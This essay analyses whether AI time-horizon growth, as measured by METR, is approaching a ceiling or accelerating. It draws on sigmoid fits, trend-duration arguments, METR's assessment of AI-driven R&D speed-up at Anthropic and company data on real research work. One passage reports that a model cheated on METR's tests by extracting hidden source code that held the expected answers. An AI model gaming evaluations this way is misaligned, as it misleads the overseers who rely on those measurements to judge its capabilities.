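On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that a model gets half of its attempts right on every 2-hour task. METR's human testers came to the tasks without background, much like new hires, so a model with a 2-hour horizon cannot do everything that an experienced employee can do in two hours. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but at very different levels.

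### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In its original paper, from March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered a sigmoid, but put its inflection point far in the future.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the same data and got a very different answer. They fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 models that were state of the art when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted their preprint.

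They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their account, models improved exponentially until about 2023 because developers added data and parameters, and this became too expensive to continue. Training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then kept the trend going. Their formula multiplies the two:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is base ability, r is reasoning ability (zero for models that don't reason), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the version they favour, b and r each follow a sigmoid over time. The fitted curves have inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

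When the contributions of different technologies multiply, capability can keep looking exponential because one technology can take off as another levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then by smaller and smaller percentages as each technology levels off, and it stalls after the last one does. On this view, progress continues only if somebody finds another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

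The table gives the errors they reported, with the square root added as a rough measure of the typical miss.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two factors, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two factors, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two factors, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

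The single sigmoid fits best by a wide margin, but Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they had used to fit the curves, and their two-factor models have more parameters than METR's, which makes a good fit easier. They said that the assumption of multiplication still needed a lot of validation. They also called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

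### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues also conceded that the comparison wasn't fair, because they had fitted the curves in different ways. METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, but Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid to the horizon itself and scored every curve by its error in the horizon, not the logarithm.

Suppose a curve puts one model at 150 minutes when METR measured 180, and another at 40 seconds when METR measured 5 minutes. The squared errors are 900 and about 19, so the second miss barely affects a fit in minutes. A fit in natural logarithms depends on the factor by which the curve was off, which is 1.2 for the first model and 7.5 for the second. The squared errors are then about 0.03 and 4.1, so the second miss accounts for nearly all of the total.

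So the few most recent models determine the shape of a curve fitted in minutes, while early models count as much as recent ones in a fit to logarithms. The 40 seconds in the example is plausible. A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025, extended back from the horizons of o3 and GPT-5, would give GPT-4 a horizon of roughly 40 seconds, whereas METR originally measured about 5 minutes.

Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's uncertainty is closer to a percentage than to a fixed number of minutes. The single sigmoid's typical miss of 5 minutes is also far smaller than the uncertainty in two-hour horizons, which suggests that the sigmoid was partly fitting noise.

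### The ceiling that the fit implied

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fitted inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. The leading models on either side of that date were o3, released in April with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. Interpolating between them gives a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection point, and therefore a ceiling of roughly 3 hours 25 minutes.

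*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizons of the next leading Claude models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November.

| Model | Time horizon (50%) | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
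| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 8 |

The sigmoid was out of date before the preprint appeared, because METR had added Opus 4.5 to its public chart on 19 December 2025. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but even its lower bound is well above the ceiling. METR used new tasks for the last row, so the multiple in that row is only approximate.

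The two-factor model stayed consistent with the measurements a little longer. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. If base ability had nearly stopped growing and reasoning was halfway to its maximum in June 2026, capability could at most double from there. METR's original trend, which was at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, gives about 5 hours for that summer. The ceiling would then be roughly 10 hours, which the best public models have also exceeded.

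### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Ge and colleagues could hardly have got the ceiling right except by luck, and the algebra shows why. Write the logistic curve as

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point. While h is far below K, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes almost nothing:

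h(t) ≈ K · e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K · e^(−r·t₀)) · e^(rt)

K and t₀ now appear only in the product K·e^(−r·t₀). Doubling the ceiling K and moving the inflection point t₀ one doubling time later leaves that product unchanged. The early data can therefore determine the growth rate and the product, but not the ceiling. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve, warning that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

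For example, suppose two models of progress both start at 1 hour and double about every 3.6 months at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After a year they reach 9.2 and 10.0 hours, a difference no existing test could detect. After three years they reach 91 and 506 hours.

On a logistic curve, the ceiling shows up in the data only as growth slows. The percentage growth rate is r(1 − h/K), where h is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when h is far below K. The rate therefore falls linearly as h rises toward K.

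| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time if it started at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4 months |
| 25% | 75% | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months |

If language models had a ceiling of 270 hours on METR's tasks, ten times the best horizon in November 2026, growth would have slowed by only 10% so far. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by up to almost 10%, so a slowdown of that size could not be distinguished from the effect of the method chosen. A ceiling of 54 hours would be easier to detect, because the doubling time would already have risen to 7.2 months.

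The trend is therefore decent evidence against a ceiling just above today's horizons, but almost no evidence for or against one ten times higher. There would also be little warning of a slowdown, because at this pace a logistic curve takes less than a year to go from 10% of its ceiling to 50%.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis quantified this problem by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and every point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. METR's horizons are much less accurate than that. The other condition is hard to apply when the ceiling is unknown, because you need to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve.

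### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in it with estimated lengths above 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. From May, METR's chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a test is saturated, it is hard to tell whether a model's capability has levelled off or is too high for the test to measure.

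The November update added much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted the same tasks.

It makes little sense to infer a plateau from the 12 hours measured in February and the 27 measured in November, because the newer measurement uses harder tasks. Taken at face value, the two figures imply barely more than one doubling in nine months, which would be a sharp slowdown. But the February figure came from the saturated suite, and if the true figure was nearer to 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time was about 3.8 months. It is better to compare growth rates that METR and others have each calculated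 on a single set of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated the earlier rates in August 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| First part of 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

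The measured growth rate has nearly doubled, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days to about 110. This is a problem for any simple S-curve, because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start. The same is true of a product of logistic curves, such as the simplified model of Ge and colleagues. Growth under their full two-factor formula can speed up for a while when reasoning is new, but it should have been slowing by late 2026.

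However, the growth rate may have stopped rising. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow little faster than the whole budget. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet, though the prediction also covers 2027.

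The results were worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models still reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, so the bar is evidently lower than real usefulness. Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

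Designing an evaluation is a small piece of AI research, and lacking such a skill could be what keeps AI from improving itself. The results show a lag, but the models are still improving, at a rate the results can't establish. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that there are few judgment tasks and that METR mostly estimated the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them. The METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

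### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

A growth rate that rises over time could result from the particular tasks METR uses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

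Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, used it to predict the later ones, then added another data point and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months. This is a much fairer test than measuring error on the data used for fitting, because a curve that fits noise tends to predict badly.

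Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data did not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also warns that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so the acceleration may be real but not extend to all capabilities.

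None of the eight curves Epoch fitted levels off towards a ceiling, so Epoch could find acceleration or steady progress but did not test for a ceiling. Still, even the measure that showed no acceleration showed steady progress. Epoch agrees with Ge and colleagues about the cause of the recent gains, but they differ over whether reasoning is a one-time boost that wears off. METR's later figures suggest that it had not worn off by November.

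### How far to trust the METR graph

Most criticism of the graph is about the tasks, which are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and a computer can mark them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR agrees, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. This criticism is a strong objection to reading 27 hours as "AI can do any 27-hour job". It is weaker support for a low ceiling, because a shorter horizon can still be growing, and cyberattacks are among the tasks that a computer can mark.

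The long end of the scale has also relied on very few tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only six samples covered the range from 2 to 4 hours, and most came from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. This kind of gaming would not support the ceiling hypothesis, because a model trained to win hacking contests has moved towards one of the danger thresholds. METR has since added more long tasks.

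A model can also cheat on the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

Statistical choices also affect the measured horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, and that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

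These errors are big when estimating what a model can do today, but they hardly affect whether it will pass a given level. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by giving the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the long tasks are longer than they look, and the trend is even faster.

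The same proportional increase in task length may also add more difficulty at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models probably looks more impressive than it was. But the leading models had passed that range by early 2025, so it can't explain the faster growth since then.

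The scale may stop meaning much for very long tasks. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, while a project that takes one person a year is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If large projects always split cleanly into smaller jobs, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. For those, a ceiling of 100 or 200 hours on the tasks a single agent can do would put no clear limit on what a large team could do.

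Forecasts can also be too high, as Cotra's revised one may have been. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra called that far too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to the January guess, although the harder tasks make the comparison imperfect.

### Predicting when a trend will end

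If the curve doesn't reveal the ceiling, we can ask how long trends usually last. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this doesn't tell you when. He gives three examples of people who predicted a leveling-off too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power, and the third example is the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues.

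Alexander is a little hard on them, given how many qualifications they attached. Three failures don't show how often such predictions fail, and Alexander acknowledges that the airspeed record did stop rising. His stronger argument is that anyone who expects AI to stop short of a frightening level should either model the causes, such as data centres and algorithms, or accept a default for processes that nobody understands.

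The default it proposes is Lindy's Law, on which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose you come across a trend at a random point in its life. If it is a years old, the chance that it continues for at least another s years is

a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so a is 7, and the median forecast is that the trend lasts another seven years. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends before then. Alexander doubts whether the distribution behind this calculation means anything for AI.

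The chance that the trend ends within the next two years depends heavily on when it began. If it began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it is a little over two years old and the chance is nearly 50%. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, the chance is about 12%.

The rule has not done well on this trend either. In 2020, when the trend was a year old, the rule gave a 67% chance that it would end within two years, and in 2022 it still gave 40%. Under the rule, only one in seven trends that reach the age of one should reach the age of seven. The trend's survival hardly refutes the rule, because people mostly do this calculation for trends that have lasted long enough to be noticed. For the airspeed record, the rule would have overestimated how long progress would continue. In 1976, 73 years after the first powered flight, it would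 have predicted several more decades of faster aircraft.

The 22% figure is rough but not negligible, and a believer in a ceiling could reasonably cite it. However, the ceiling hypothesis also requires the trend to end just below the danger threshold D. Suppose that D is three years away at the current pace, and that "just below" means within the last year of progress before D. The trend then has to last two more years but not three. The chance of that is 7/9 − 7/10, or about 8%, if we count the trend from 2019, and about 10% if we count it from September 2024. Both figures assume that no language model has already crossed D.

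## Measurements of AI at work inside AI companies

Test results can show a trend but not its cause. The fast-takeoff view is that AI will increasingly drive the trend by doing the research that leads to the next models. The best place to check this is inside the companies that build the models. They can also see how well AI does on work not designed as a test.

For most of 2026, the public had to rely on what the companies chose to report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer contributes about eight times as much code as in earlier years, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then-unreleased Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times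 faster in April 2026. This is a large improvement on one narrow task whose result is easy to measure.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are also not very reliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

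### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then took a much closer look in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

The fullest public summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

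METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date each model by the day most employees got access to it, so the trend doesn't depend on when Anthropic launches a product. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares METR's estimates of the current rate with the earlier rate.

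| Basis of the estimate | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading.

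All of these figures are above 1, which counts against the view that language models are already levelling off. Steady exponential growth in time horizons appears as a roughly straight line on the index, so levelling off along a logistic curve should have produced a figure below 1. But 1.1 is close to no change, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between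 capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

I still give the assessment a lot of weight, because some of the people who study this closely had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimate was similar to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, but Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. But the two estimates are not independent, since both rest on Anthropic's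 data.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding in the assessment for the ceiling hypothesis, but it is among the hardest to verify because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. It also covers only one year, so it does not rule out a shortage of data or money that begins in 2029.

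### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Companies can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as hiring more people. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would have sped up by about 20% without it. METR thinks that other factors probably had more influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

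Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × E^0.45, where L is research labour and E is the computing power for experiments. If AI doubled L and the company doubled E, progress would double, because the exponents add up to 1. If only L doubled, progress would be 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. So AI labour by itself would provide 46% of the increase from doubling both.

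This correction is reasonable, although Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives. It matters most for an explosion driven by software alone, which would have to happen without many extra chips. It matters less for whether capability passes the danger threshold D, since a company's progress is still faster even if the speedup comes partly from more chips.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a new family of Anthropic models above the Opus family, scored much higher than the models before it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate. On this reading, dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. Two of the eleven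 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

Even allowing for a one-time jump, growth was faster afterwards. A jump alone would be a problem for the claim that AI is driving progress, because a company can't repeat one at will. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of the unreleased models rule out the argument that Mythos was a jump and nothing else had changed, which someone could make from the public models alone.

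METR has also begun to test AI's effect on researchers with a randomised experiment instead of relying on their impressions. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from replacing one AI model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot covered only one task, and it was the easily measured kind that suits AI best.

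### Cotra's extrapolation

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software progress must have more than doubled. If chips normally provide between a third and a half of all progress, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
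2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of labour, which brings the current figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. METR's doubts about staff surveys apply here too, so the match is only weak evidence.

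A tenfold speed-up here means that every researcher would get ten days of work done in a day, including thinking and meetings, which is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition and called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Either AI improved dramatically in the following six months, or one of these estimates is far off.

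Cotra then extrapolates that if "acceleration compounds", superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within a year. The forecast depends on that condition, as a hypothetical example shows. If the pace of progress doubles, progress that used to take a year takes six months. If the pace doubles again after each such step, the next step takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, and the total never exceeds 12 months. If the pace instead stays at double, five steps take two and a half years.

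METR's data show that the pace has increased, but not that each increase leads to another. Cotra's own arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that it does. If it took ten times the labour to double the pace, doubling it again might take another factor of ten, or more, unless experiments also get cheaper. AI could supply the extra labour, since a company can run many copies of a good automated researcher, but those copies would compete with the experiments for chips.

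### Three stages of the feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the prediction that AI will soon do all AI research from the prediction that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson thinks the METR report strongly supports the first, because AI is already much better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised.

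It supports the second only moderately. For an explosion, the loop of AI improving AI has to get stronger over time, even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson divides that loop into three stages:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** A moderate rise in the capability index went with a large increase in labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before.
- **More labour provides more research effort overall.** The pace roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. This counts against the strictest version of the compute-bottleneck objection. The shortage could still come later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.
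- **More research effort produces better models.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress simply getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson raises the estimate for this stage only a little.

Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of at least one stage. Someone who doubts that AI provided much labour, for example, must conclude that people's research was unusually productive.

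Tadepalli's argument avoids this choice. If Anthropic also increased its computing power for experiments much faster than before, total effort rose for a reason outside the loop, and none of the three stages has to be stronger than people thought. This would especially weaken the evidence on bottlenecks, because Davidson assumes that only labour has accelerated. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much computing power its experiments used.

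The third stage is closest to the returns parameter r, and the assessment leaves open whether r is above or below 1. Davidson says an explosion "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and doesn't think society could handle that.

### How agents do on real research work

Other companies' data are less dramatic. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that its overall progress probably lags behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set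 the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined what agents do well and what they do poorly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports three of its results. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on OpenAI's inference software, which runs a finished model to produce answers.

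According to the same report, some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over a working year. OpenAI pays less for computing than it charges customers, so the true cost may be much lower. Even so, a company can't double its spending per researcher many more times unless agents get cheaper or more useful.

Google's October safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI is automating some components of that work, with people still involved.

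This finding and Anthropic's could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic may have better models or use them more, and the companies don't measure acceleration in the same way. AI can also be very good at parts of research without speeding up the whole by much, because the other parts take as long as before. If AI does half of a project's work ten times faster and can't help with the other half, the project takes 55% as long, so it goes only 1.8 times faster. If AI does only a tenth of the work ten times faster, the overall gain is about 10%, which Google could fairly call insignificant.

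The half that AI can't help with is the kind of weak link described earlier, and OpenAI's inference software may be a real example. But the weakness would produce a ceiling only if it persisted through many more generations of models.

### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do. Naam compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside the companies with the METR time horizon that forecasters derive from a model's score on the Epoch index, both at 80% success. The ratios between the two are very large. The table includes *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario from the AI Futures Project.

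| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's real-work horizon | Multiple of Google's real-work horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index-based estimate for the leading models, 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, so the real-work horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening.

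Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The 27 hours in METR's November update was a horizon at 50% success, and GPT-5's horizon at 80% was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. At the same proportion, 27 hours at 50% would be about 5 hours at 80%, far below the 26.7 hours that the index implied for September. Using 5 hours instead of 26.7 reduces the largest ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 25, which is still very large.

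Using an 80% success threshold also makes performance on real work look worse than a 50% threshold would. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must be around two hours. On METR's curve, they can have that horizon and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes only if success falls very gradually as tasks get longer. The agents evidently fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so something other than length must cause many of the failures.

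Naam considers three objections to the argument: the index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead, and some of the real tasks might be impossible.

The objection about the index is fair, but it can't explain the low numbers from OpenAI and Google, which don't depend on the index.

The suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead is harder to assess, because outsiders mostly have to trust the company's own figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That looks like rapid progress on messy real work, but nobody outside the company audited the figure, and it doesn't come with a task length that would allow a comparison. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants it to publish the kind of data that OpenAI does.

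Impossible tasks could have an especially large effect on the 80% horizon. A real task may fail because the instructions were wrong or the idea behind an experiment didn't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible for any model, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with β = 1, that cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter to a sixteenth of the 50% horizon on possible tasks. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

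People would also fail at impossible tasks, so the fairest comparison would give some of the same tasks to OpenAI's researchers. But impossible tasks seem unlikely to explain most of the failures on inference software, unless nobody could do three quarters of that work.

### A ceiling or a lag

Naam is probably right that AI is much less reliable at real research than its benchmark horizons suggest. This is a good argument against expecting superintelligence within months, but weak evidence for a ceiling, since a short horizon can still be growing.

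A widening gap doesn't imply a ceiling on real-work horizons either. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every 7, a 33-fold gap would grow to about 100-fold within a year, even though both horizons grew exponentially. The next table shows how long a real-work horizon of 12 minutes at 80% success would take to reach an eight-hour working day. The doubling times are assumptions, because four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend.

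| Doubling time of the real-work horizon | Time until it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.6 years |
| 7 months | 3.1 years |
| 12 months | 5.3 years |

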